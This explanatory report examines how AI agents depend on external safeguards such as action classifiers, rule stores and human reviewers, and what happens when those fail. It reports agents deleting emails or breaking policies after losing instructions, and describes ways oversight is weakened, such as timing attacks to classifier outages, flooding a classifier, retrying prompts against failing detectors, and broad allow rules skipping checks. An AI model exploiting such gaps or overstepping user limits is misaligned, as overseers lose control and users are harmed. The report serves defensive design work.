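# When One AI System's Safety Depends on Another System Staying Up

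## How an AI system's safety comes to rest on a separate component

Many AI systems that act on their own, such as agents that write code, send email or place orders, depend partly on something outside the model to keep them safe. A second program checks each action, a database supplies the rules, or a person approves the risky steps. In this report, a safeguard is any separate component that keeps an AI system safe in this way, and the dependent system is the AI system that relies on it. Safeguards depend on servers, networks and staff rotas, all of which sometimes fail. Engineers of power plants and aircraft have faced the same problem with protective equipment for decades, and much of the theory comes from them.

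A hypothetical wholesaler of hospital supplies uses an AI agent for its purchasing. The agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop to read stock levels, write to suppliers, place orders and pay invoices. It takes about 1,000 actions an hour. Before each action runs, the agent's software sends it to an action classifier, a smaller model that another firm runs as a cloud service. The classifier returns "allow", "block" or "refer to a person". At the start of each session, the software also loads the company's standing instructions from a data store, including one that forbids payment into a supplier's new bank account until a person has confirmed the change. Large payments and any actions the classifier refers wait in a queue for human reviewers.

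The classifier is a guardrail, a separate classifier or rule set that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. It needs no cooperation from the agent. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) says external guardrails limit what an agent can do "whatever the model is disposed to do". The instruction store is a source of context, so it works only if the model has the rule in its input and follows it. The reviewers are overseers. They are slow, but they can do things neither program can, such as phone the supplier.

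Some real products have a similar design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent whose riskier actions go to a separate classifier before they run. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, but not read-only tools or edits inside the project folder. This arrangement became the product's default in August 2026 (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, had earlier prototyped something even closer to the wholesaler's set-up, in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sensitive ones went to a person over the messaging service Slack. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions in the user's place (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous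 human oversight*). *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) proposes a general design with all three kinds of safeguard, in which supervisory models assess each consequential action and the surrounding software can then permit it, escalate it to a person or trigger a safe fallback.

### Why builders keep safeguards outside the model

The alternative is to train the safe behaviour into the model itself. Model makers do this too, but retraining is slow and, as *SafeHarbor* (2026) points out, expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal safety model that reads its policy each time it is used, so staff can change the policy faster than they could retrain even a classifier. The wholesaler benefits even more from keeping its rule about bank accounts outside the model. No model maker will train that rule in, and the company can change it by editing one line in the store.

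A separate guardrail also works with any model. Liao, in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, presents a Cloudflare service that sits between an application and its model providers and applies the same checks to all of them. A customer can switch from one provider's model to another's and keep the guardrail. (The checking model runs on Cloudflare's own platform, so the customer keeps that dependency as well.)

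The strongest reason to use a separate component is probably its independence. *AgentTrust* (2026) argues for its design on the grounds that an external verifier catches mistakes the trained model still makes. This works only if whatever misled the agent can't also influence the verifier. Anthropic therefore strips the agent's own explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input, leaving the user's messages and the bare commands. The classifier then never receives the reasoning that convinced an agent a deletion was fine, or the content of a malicious web page that has hijacked the agent. Google took the same approach in Chrome, where a separate model, isolated from untrusted content, vets the browser agent's actions.

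These checks use compute, take time, and sometimes block harmless work. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute in some launches, though Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra compute for a newer design at about 1%. The auto-mode classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, which would mean four false blocks an hour at the wholesaler's pace.

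Under the older arrangement, Claude Code asked the user before each risky step. This was a weak check, since users accepted 93% of the requests, often without much attention. But if the user was away, the agent waited. A cloud classifier removes the need for the user to be present, but it adds a service that can be down while the agent is still running.

### A test for safety dependency

An AI system has a safety dependency when one of its safety properties holds only while another system works and can be reached. A test can show whether a component creates such a dependency. The tester picks one safety property, for instance that no money goes to an unconfirmed bank account, then removes the component, leaves the model, tools and requests unchanged, and checks whether the property still holds. If it does not, the property depends on that component.

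Chen (2026) ran essentially this test on context in *Governance Decay*. Seven models worked through nine tasks, each of which paired a policy with a later request that would break it. No model broke the policy when it was in view, but the models carried out the forbidden action in 47% of runs without it. Chen then gave one model, GLM-5.1, a summary of the session that left the policy out, and it broke the policy 60% of the time. Adding the policy back to the same summary reduced violations to zero. The two summaries differed only in the policy, which is strong evidence that leaving it out caused the violations.

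The answer can differ from one property to the next, even for the same model. Chen also measured violations after compaction, a routine step in which an agent's software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a short summary. Violations of a rule against emailing outsiders rose by 62 percentage points, and violations of a $100 spending limit rose by 43. Disclosing a customer's social security number and switching off audit logs did not become more common, presumably because the models had already learned to refuse in training. The wholesaler's bank-account rule looks much more like the spending limit, so its agent probably needs the store to follow that rule. The agent would probably keep customers' personal data private even without the store.

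"Leave all else unchanged" is a hard condition to meet. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to delete nothing until told. They had in mind *Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database, in which Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an agent tried to delete her emails after compaction lost a similar instruction. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 afterwards. When the researchers restated the instruction straight after compaction, it still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. If the missing instruction were the only cause, restating it should have brought that figure close to zero, so the summary probably changed other things too. In one session printed in the paper, the summary had recast the task as deleting promotional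 mail and spam.

Many dependencies do not affect safety. If the wholesaler's price feed goes down, the agent cannot compare offers and orders pile up, but no money goes to the wrong account. In reliability engineering, *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) defines a critical dependency as one whose malfunction causes a corresponding malfunction in the service. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* distinguishes hard dependencies, without which a system cannot function, from soft ones, whose absence can go unnoticed or be tolerable for a while.

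These terms mislead when applied to a safeguard. If the wholesaler's classifier is switched off and the agent carries on, orders still flow, so the classifier is a soft dependency by AWS's definition. Treynor and colleagues list failing open, which means carrying on as if the check had passed, among the remedies for a dependency that is down too often, though they add that the safe choice varies with the context. For a check on payments, failing open keeps the service up but gives up the protection. An agent that fails closed, blocking every action until the classifier answers, keeps the protection but loses the service. The safety property then still holds under the counterfactual test, and only the agent's usefulness depends on the classifier.

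### Outages and errors

A safeguard has an outage when it gives the system that depends on it no result, or gives one too late to use. It makes an error when its result arrives on time but is wrong. If the safeguard is a classifier, better training reduces its errors but doesn't prevent outages, such as one caused by a cut cable.

Four terms from reliability engineering help describe an outage precisely. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a bad configuration file. A failure is the event in which a component stops delivering correct service. An outage is the period from the failure until service returns. A failure domain is the set of components that one fault can take down together; *Describing fault domains* calls this a fault domain. The standard taxonomy, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, uses some of these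 words differently. Its "outage" includes periods of wrong answers, and it also defines an "error" as a bad internal state that may lead to a failure. But it makes the same distinction under other names, separating content failures, where the information is wrong, from timing failures, where it arrives too early or too late, with complete silence as a further case.

The builders of the dependent system decide when an answer is late. If the wholesaler's engineers set a limit of two seconds for the classifier, an answer after three seconds is an outage, even if the supplier recorded no fault. The limit for the human reviewers might be an hour, in which case a public holiday with nobody on duty is also an outage.

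Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which the coding agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. The classifier at least checked each of these actions, which it cannot do during an outage.

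### Availability and unguarded exposure

Availability is the share of time a component works. Treynor and colleagues calculate it as MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR), where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to repair. A classifier that on average runs for 199 hours and then takes one hour to restore has an availability of 199/200, or 99.5%. Safety depends on how often the agent can reach a working classifier, because one that runs perfectly behind a broken network connection is no use to it.

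Suppose the wholesaler's agent is up 99.9% of the time, its classifier is up 99.5% of the time, and their outages are independent. If the agent may act only when both are up, purchasing runs 99.4% of the time (0.999 × 0.995 ≈ 0.994) and stops for about 52 hours a year. The agent's own outages account for fewer than nine of those hours.

If the agent instead keeps working without the classifier, purchasing stops only when the agent itself is down. This creates unguarded exposure, the time or number of actions during which the dependent system acts without its safeguard. Here the exposure lasts 0.999 × 0.005 of the year, or about 44 hours. At 1,000 actions an hour, about 44,000 actions run unchecked.

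| Classifier availability | Hours stopped per year, if the agent waits | Unguarded hours per year, if it carries on | Unchecked actions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 52.5 | 43.8 | 43,800 |
| 99.9% | 17.5 | 8.8 | 8,800 |
| 99.99% | 9.6 | 0.9 | 880 |

The last row follows a Google rule of thumb that Treynor and colleagues call the rule of the extra 9, under which a critical dependency should have one more nine in its availability than the service that needs it. All of these figures are rough. AWS warns that multiplying availabilities gives only a rough order of magnitude, because published availabilities are estimates and many services do better than they promise. The figures also assume that components fail independently. A fault that stops both the agent and the classifier reduces the exposure, because the agent is not acting during that part of the outage, but a fault that stops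 both a safeguard and its backup increases it.

The total also doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. An availability of 99.5% could mean 44 one-hour outages with about 1,000 unchecked actions in each, or a single outage of nearly two days with all 44,000. Staff who take three hours to notice the problem and halt the agent would prevent nearly all the unchecked actions in the long outage, but none in the one-hour outages.

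How much the 44 hours of outages matter depends on how often the classifier misses dangerous actions while it is running. Suppose the wholesaler's classifier misses 17% of them, as Anthropic's did, and that dangerous actions are equally likely at all times. Over a year, about 17.4% of dangerous actions get through, only about 3% of those during outages. On these numbers, the wholesaler should improve the classifier first. Outages account for a larger share as classifiers improve, and at a miss rate of 0.5% they would account for half of the dangerous actions that get through.

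Averages also don't show what happens when an agent keeps trying. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, so an agent that repeatedly attempts something harmful will probably reach the limit, even if the classifier misses one attempt in six. If the wholesaler had copied that rule but let its agent keep running while the classifier was down, there would be no denials to count, and the agent could keep trying until the classifier came back.

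## What a system does when its safeguard does not answer

When the wholesaler's classifier misses its two-second limit, the agent's software still has to handle the action it was about to run. Its engineers can choose from four responses.

The software can fail open, which keeps purchasing going without the check, or fail closed, which stops purchasing until the classifier responds. If the missing safeguard is the instruction store, the software can fail stale, which means using the last known good copy of the safeguard's data, such as this morning's instructions. Purchasing then stays protected as long as nobody has changed the instructions since. The software can also fall back to a human, who allows or refuses each waiting action.

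The human fallback is a compromise only if the reviewer has time to read each action, and at 1,000 actions an hour a single reviewer has 3.6 seconds for each. A careful reviewer would fall behind at once and most purchasing would stop, much as if the agent had failed closed. Keeping up would mean approving actions almost without reading them, which would be close to failing open.

Failing stale works for rules, lists and other data that stay valid for a while, but not for the classifier's verdicts, because a verdict on one invoice doesn't apply to another. The engineers can also choose a different response for each kind of action, so that stock queries fail open and payments fail closed.

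### What guardrail products do by default

TrueFoundry sells a gateway that runs guardrails on requests to models and on calls to tools. Its *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* describes three settings. "Enforce" blocks a request if the guardrail finds a violation, times out or breaks. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets requests through if the guardrail breaks. "Audit" logs requests without blocking any. TrueFoundry calls Enforce But Ignore On Error "the safest default" because an outage at the guardrail's provider won't break the customer's app. It would be the wrong setting for the wholesaler's payments, and TrueFoundry points customers who need strict compliance to Enforce.

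Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps checks prompts on their way to a customer's model. *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (Radwan and Deschamps, 2025) describes the design under the product's earlier name. Several detectors examine each prompt in parallel, and after two seconds the service goes ahead with whatever results it has. Customers write rules that act on those results, such as blocking any prompt with an unsafe topic. According to Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection*, the field that such a rule checks is true if the detector found a topic on its list, such as violent crime or self-harm. A detector that misses the two-second limit has found nothing, so the rule presumably lets the prompt through, which amounts to failing open, though Cloudflare doesn't use that term.

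On 27 October 2026 this detector was failing intermittently. Cloudflare announced the fault at 16:31 UTC in *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) and said three minutes later that it was working on a fix. It did not say in either update whether unchecked prompts had reached customers' models. If the detector still used the 2025 design, they probably had.

Failing open is an especially poor choice when a fault is intermittent. Suppose a detector fails at random on one prompt in ten and is otherwise perfect. Someone who sends the same forbidden prompt ten times then has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If the service fails closed instead, it wrongly blocks one honest prompt in ten, but an honest user can also try again, and only one in a thousand will meet three failures in a row. (Retries do add load to a service that may already be struggling.)

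### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent mostly fails closed. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the order in which the software decides on an action. The user's own rules come first and can allow an action, block it or force a prompt. Read-only actions and edits in the working folder skip the classifier, except for edits to certain protected files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including messages to other agents.

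A user's allow rules can let commands skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python command, but keeps narrow ones, such as one that allows a project's test command. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let a command with a destructive argument run without the classifier checking it, and offers a setting that sends almost all shell commands to the classifier.

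When the classifier gives no usable verdict, the system's response depends on the cause. The table combines the current documentation with the May 2026 text of Anthropic's *Error reference*, which covers overload, unreadable answers and long conversations.

| Problem | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The classifier's model is overloaded | Blocks the action; the agent sees a message and usually retries |
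| The classifier returns an unreadable answer | Blocks the action |
| Anthropic's server, which now does the checking in many sessions, returns no verdict | Blocks the action, and can end the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier to read | Asks the user; aborts the run if it is non-interactive |
| Auto mode is unavailable when a session starts | Starts in manual mode, which asks the user before most risky actions |
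| The classifier is unavailable to review a subagent's finished work | Delivers the subagent's report with a note to verify the work |

Blocking is less disruptive here than it would be at the wholesaler, because the agent can keep reading, searching and editing files while it waits. In the last row, the system fails open with a warning. This is reasonable because the subagent's individual actions have already gone through the same checks as the main agent's.

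When a conversation is too long for the classifier, Anthropic advises the user to compact it. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check to find limits the user has stated, such as "don't push", and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message that set the limit. The classifier may then work again but without that instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

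The limit of three blocks in a row or 20 in a session also works differently when nobody is there to ask. In early 2026, Anthropic said that an unattended run would end when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the software still refuses the action, but the agent keeps working. If the wholesaler copied the current design for overnight purchasing, it would need its own rule for stopping an agent that keeps trying.

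### What the human fallback is worth

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people block dangerous commands compared with the classifier. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work through coding sessions, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

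A system that falls back to a person for quick approvals may stop only about one dangerous action in seven. The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. During a short outage, people who have seen few prompts that day might do about as well as the testers did at the start. During a long outage, they would probably get worse as they answer more prompts.

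People added even less as a second check. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, the testers caught six.

The figure may not carry over to real work, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving a deletion. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product. Its data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model did the grading.

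People review some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. This suggests that when the classifier goes down, the wholesaler should not send its reviewers actions one at a time. It could hold the payments and ask for approval of one list an hour, with payments to new bank accounts at the top. The reviewers would also have time to phone a supplier, which none of Anthropic's testers could do.

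### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites. Its Bot Management service uses a machine-learning model to score every request for how likely it is to come from a bot. A low score means a likely bot, and site owners write rules that block requests with low scores. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

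On 18 November 2025 the file grew too large for the software that read it. Cloudflare (2025) traced the problem to a change its engineers made to a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that builds the file did not filter by database name, so after the change it also returned duplicate rows from a second, underlying database. The file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200, and the software had memory for at most 200.

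Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one. The new version had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. In effect it failed closed, although nobody had decided that losing a bot score should stop all traffic. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, testing from outside, also received errors, without the components that normally challenge suspected bots.

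The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero. Sites that blocked bots by score turned away large numbers of real visitors, while sites that did not use the score were unaffected. The customers' rules still received a score, but it was wrong. Whether a stand-in value like this blocks traffic or admits it depends on the rules that use it. These rules treated zero as the sign of a bot, whereas in AI Security for Apps a missing detection is treated like a safe prompt.

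Cloudflare's email filter lost access to a source of information about senders' reputations and kept running without it. Mail still arrived, but the filter detected spam less accurately and missed some messages from newly registered domains. Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers. Another product, Access, which controls who can log in to companies' internal applications, failed closed. Most new logins ended at an error page, and none of those users reached the application. People who had already logged in could keep working.

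Engineers took over three hours to restore most traffic. The database cluster was partway through the permissions change, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which machine built it. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down, by coincidence. At 13:05 the engineers moved Access and a storage service back to an older version of the proxy, which reduced the damage. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had a known good file in place by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

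Aaron Turner of IANS Research, quoted in Krebs on Security (2025), estimated that several high-profile sites bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours to stay online. In effect, they failed open manually, giving up Cloudflare's firewall as well as its bot detection. Many other customers would have found this hard because they could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel or also relied on Cloudflare for their domain names.

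### Failing stale, and when old data is unsafe

By spring 2026 Cloudflare had changed its products to fail stale wherever possible. If the bot detector receives a file it cannot read, it now keeps using the old one. If it has no old file, it fails open, because Cloudflare considers unscored traffic much better than downtime. For other products, Cloudflare chose between failing open and failing closed case by case.

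It also stopped sending most configuration changes to the whole network at once. A new system releases them in stages, watches for problems and reverses the changes that cause them. Staged release matters because failing stale only helps if the software can tell that the new data is bad. The November file exceeded a fixed limit, which is easy to detect. A file of the right size with the wrong contents would have loaded normally, and staged release might not catch it either if the only symptom was a few more bots getting through.

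Cloudflare's engineers had also depended on the company's own security products to reach the tools they needed for repairs. Cloudflare built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services and rehearsed them in April 2026 with more than 200 people.

Old data is safe to use if nothing important has changed since it was copied. If the wholesaler's staff change the standing instructions about once a month, at random times, a three-hour-old copy has roughly a 0.4% chance of being out of date. If they also keep a list of suspended suppliers and change it four times a day, a three-hour-old copy of that list has a 39% chance of being out of date. The agent might then keep paying a supplier whose email account a fraudster took over that morning, because its copy doesn't yet show the supplier as suspended.

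Cloudflare's bot file is closer to the list of suspended suppliers. Cloudflare refreshes it every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods, and a three-hour outage would mean missing 36 updates. Keeping the old file is still sensible, since most bots active at the end of the outage were presumably around at the start, but it protects least against anything new.

Old permissions carry a similar risk. During the November outage, existing Access sessions kept working, while changes to Access settings failed or spread very slowly. An administrator who tried to revoke a dismissed employee's access that afternoon might not have succeeded. Engineers can limit this risk by giving each copy a maximum age, after which the system stops using it. The wholesaler might allow a week for the copy of its instructions and 15 minutes for the copy of the suspended-supplier list, and then hold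 payments.

### When blocking is worth its cost

Expected cost gives a simple rule for choosing between failing open and failing closed. Let *p* be the probability that an unchecked action is harmful, *H* the harm it would do, and *C* the cost of blocking it. The system should block when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

(Strictly, blocking costs nothing when the action would have been harmful, so the right-hand side should be (1 − *p*) × *C*. For small *p* the difference is negligible.)

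Suppose that one in 5,000 of the wholesaler's routine payments would go to a fraudster, that each such payment would lose $10,000, and that holding a payment until the classifier returns costs $5 in staff time and late fees. The expected loss from making a routine payment unchecked is $10,000 ÷ 5,000 = $2, which is less than the $5 cost of holding it, so the agent should pay. If one in 100 payments to a new bank account would go to a fraudster, the expected loss is $100, and the agent should hold the payment.

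Blocking can also do more harm as an outage goes on. Holding an order for surgical gloves for ten minutes does almost no harm, but after two days a hospital may run short. Some systems, such as a robotaxi in traffic, can't stop safely at all.

These numbers are based on the assumption that fraudsters are as active during an outage as at any other time, which may be wrong. Turner predicted that attackers would see in public domain records when a target had dropped Cloudflare, and would launch new attacks because its protection was gone. One company Turner was advising had seen a huge increase in logged traffic, but could not yet tell how much of it was malicious. Still, outages are often easy to notice. On 27 October, anyone could read on Cloudflare's status page that its unsafe-topic detection was failing.

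Blocking becomes the cheaper choice once fraudsters time more than about 0.75% of their attempts to fall within outages. The wholesaler's classifier is down 0.5% of the time, so if they timed all their attempts this way, fraud during outages would be 200 times as common as usual, and the expected loss on a routine payment would rise from $2 to $400. If they timed only 5% of attempts and spread the rest evenly, fraud during outages would be about 11 times as common as usual, and the expected loss would be $21.90.

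The same calculation applies to the human fallback. The table assumes that a reviewer's glance takes a minute, costs 50 cents, and stops 13.6% of harmful payments. The 13.6% figure comes from coding, so it is only a guess for payments.

| Expected cost per payment | Run unchecked | Quick human approval | Block until the classifier returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine payment, fraud evenly spread | $2.00 | $2.23 | $5.00 |
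| Routine payment, 5% of fraud timed to outages | $21.90 | $19.42 | $5.00 |
| Payment to a new account, fraud evenly spread | $100.00 | $86.90 | $5.00 |

Quick approval is never the cheapest option here, because it costs more than it saves on low-risk payments and leaves most of the risk in place on risky ones. A slower review that caught most fraud could easily be worth the money.

Attackers may also be able to cause the outage. If the wholesaler's agent fails open and a fraudster can flood the classifier with requests, the fraudster can switch the check off at will, and the usual value of *p* is a poor guide to its value during an outage. If the agent fails closed, the same flood stops purchasing, which also does damage but sends no money to the fraudster.

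### Whether blocking drives users to switch checks off

A good argument for failing open is that users will turn off a check they find annoying, and then it protects nobody. Anthropic's figures support this. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

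Failing closed can do more harm than good even if few users respond by switching the check off permanently. Failing open during outages leaves everyone unguarded 0.5% of the time. If failing closed leads one user in 200 to switch the check off permanently, average exposure is the same, and it rises if more users do so. The break-even point is higher when attackers time attacks to outages, because failing open then exposes users to more attacks. If 5% of attacks are timed this way, failing closed is better unless more than about one user in 18 switches the check off permanently.

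But Anthropic's figures are about prompts that interrupted people dozens or hundreds of times a day, so they don't show how people react to a check that stops them for an hour a few times a year. There is some evidence that users tolerate occasional blocks. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. The classifier has since blocked something in about 10% of its sessions, and Gusto has kept auto mode as its default. This evidence comes from one satisfied customer in a vendor's announcement, so it doesn't settle the question.

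Designers can also make switching off a safeguard less tempting and less harmful. Claude Code lets the agent read and edit files during a classifier outage, so users have less reason to bypass the check, and deny rules set by an administrator or user still apply if they do. The bigger danger is a temporary bypass that nobody reverses. After the November outage, Nicole Scott of Replica Cyber, also quoted by Krebs on Security, urged companies to ask whether their emergency changes had become permanent. The wholesaler could give its staff an override that expires after an hour, so that each use leaves the company exposed for no longer than that.

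## When stopping is not safe

Failing closed protects people only if the system has a safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing harm while it waits for help. Claude Code is in a safe state when its classifier is down, because a blocked command leaves every file unchanged and the agent can wait all night.

A self-driving car that stops at a junction to wait for help is not in a safe state. It probably won't hit anything, but it blocks the vehicles behind it, which may include an ambulance. Car engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. A car stopped in the middle of a junction can meet that definition because it doesn't cover the harm to people the car is holding up.

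Stopping can be the wrong response even when the car has recognized the situation correctly. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the city's fire department describes fire engines ending up nose to nose with robotaxis that had detected the siren and stopped instead of getting out of the way.

A safe state also has to last until help comes. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

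The closest thing a robotaxi has to a safe state is being parked. Even after something has gone wrong, it must still be able to find a parking space and drive there, whereas a blocked software command requires no such ability.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. This safeguard fails closed, meaning the car waits until the worker answers.

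Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city answered two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. The two filings together give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
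| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 p.m. | City dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders; Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
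| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

The last row shows how long it takes to bring a fleet to a safe state. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, but dispatchers were still calling the hotline two hours later.

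Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not go on without outside help. That is an average of about two stops per car. Some press and official accounts give the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) made the same mistake in its summary of a March hearing.

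Not all of these stops happened at dark signals. Waymo pointed out that the count also includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, and that without reviewing each stop, nobody can be certain whether the car needed help.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, and a Waymo spokesperson told KQED of 62 retrievals by roadside staff or tow trucks. Some of those cars were already parked out of traffic. The 96% figure does not account for how long each stop lasted, so it would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove off. Waymo has kept the length of the stops confidential, and its representatives would not tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

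Waymo's most favourable number has the same problem. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that the cars can handle a dark junction, but it doesn't show how long they waited first.

The waiting delayed other people, according to the city's records. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a city transit vehicle lost 41 minutes behind a Waymo car. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

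The blackout would have strained the emergency services even without robotaxis. Calls to 911 were about 40% above average, and the large majority did not concern driverless cars. The SFMTA acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also thinks its count is too low, because staff put other work ahead of writing reports during an emergency. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had to move themselves, while the city found at least four such incidents.

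Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. The city disagreed, and asked for mandatory emergency plans and access to data on where cars stop and for how long. The city's argument is stronger. The delay was more than a traffic problem for its ambulance crew, and outsiders cannot judge whether Waymo's changes are adequate without knowing how long the cars blocked the road.

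### How a large enough staff runs out

KQED reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. The 70 could be the whole workforce or the number on shift. If it is the whole workforce and everyone works 40 hours a week, only about 17 are on duty at any moment.

An example with made-up numbers shows how such a team can be large enough on most days but far too small in a blackout. Suppose 20 workers serve 800 cars, close to the ratio of 70 to 3,000. Each request takes a worker one minute, and on a normal day each car drives for an hour between requests. The cars then send about 13 requests a minute, and the workers can answer 20. Only about one request in 20 has to wait, typically for about nine seconds.

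This works because the cars need help for unrelated reasons. One has encountered a double-parked truck, while another across town can't interpret some traffic cones. The workers can expect about 790 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 28, and they can handle 1,200. If the cars' troubles are independent, demand will essentially never reach that level by chance, since it is nearly 15 standard deviations above the average.

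In a blackout, the cars' problems are no longer independent, because hundreds of cars meet the same one in the same hour. Suppose each car now drives for only 20 minutes before it needs another answer. If no car had to wait, together they would send nearly 40 requests a minute. A queue forms, but it doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests.

The average wait is easy to work out once every worker is busy. Twenty workers answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It spends 20 of those minutes driving and one being served, which leaves 19 minutes of waiting. In general,

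waiting time = (*N* × *s*) / *c* − *T* − *s*,

where *N* is the number of cars, *s* the minutes a request takes, *c* the number of workers and *T* the minutes a car drives between requests. The formula holds only when the workers can't keep up. On a normal day it gives a negative number, which means they have time to spare.

| Driving time between requests | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
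|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (normal day) | Under 1 second | Almost none |
| 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 180 |
| 20 minutes | 19 minutes | 380 |
| 10 minutes | 29 minutes | 580 |

Doubling the requests raises the wait from under a second to nine minutes. Slower answers also lengthen the wait. If each request took two minutes, perhaps because the worker had to study a crowded junction, the team would fall behind even at one request per car per hour. The queue also builds quickly, with about 150 cars waiting after the first ten minutes in the 20-minute case.

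Waymo has published neither its request rates nor its answer times, so the table can't show how long its cars actually waited. But the company's description matches the mechanism. It told the commission that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and that answers then took longer than usual.

In the example, the safeguard is down for much of the fleet because its answers come too late to use, even though no server has crashed and no worker has gone home.

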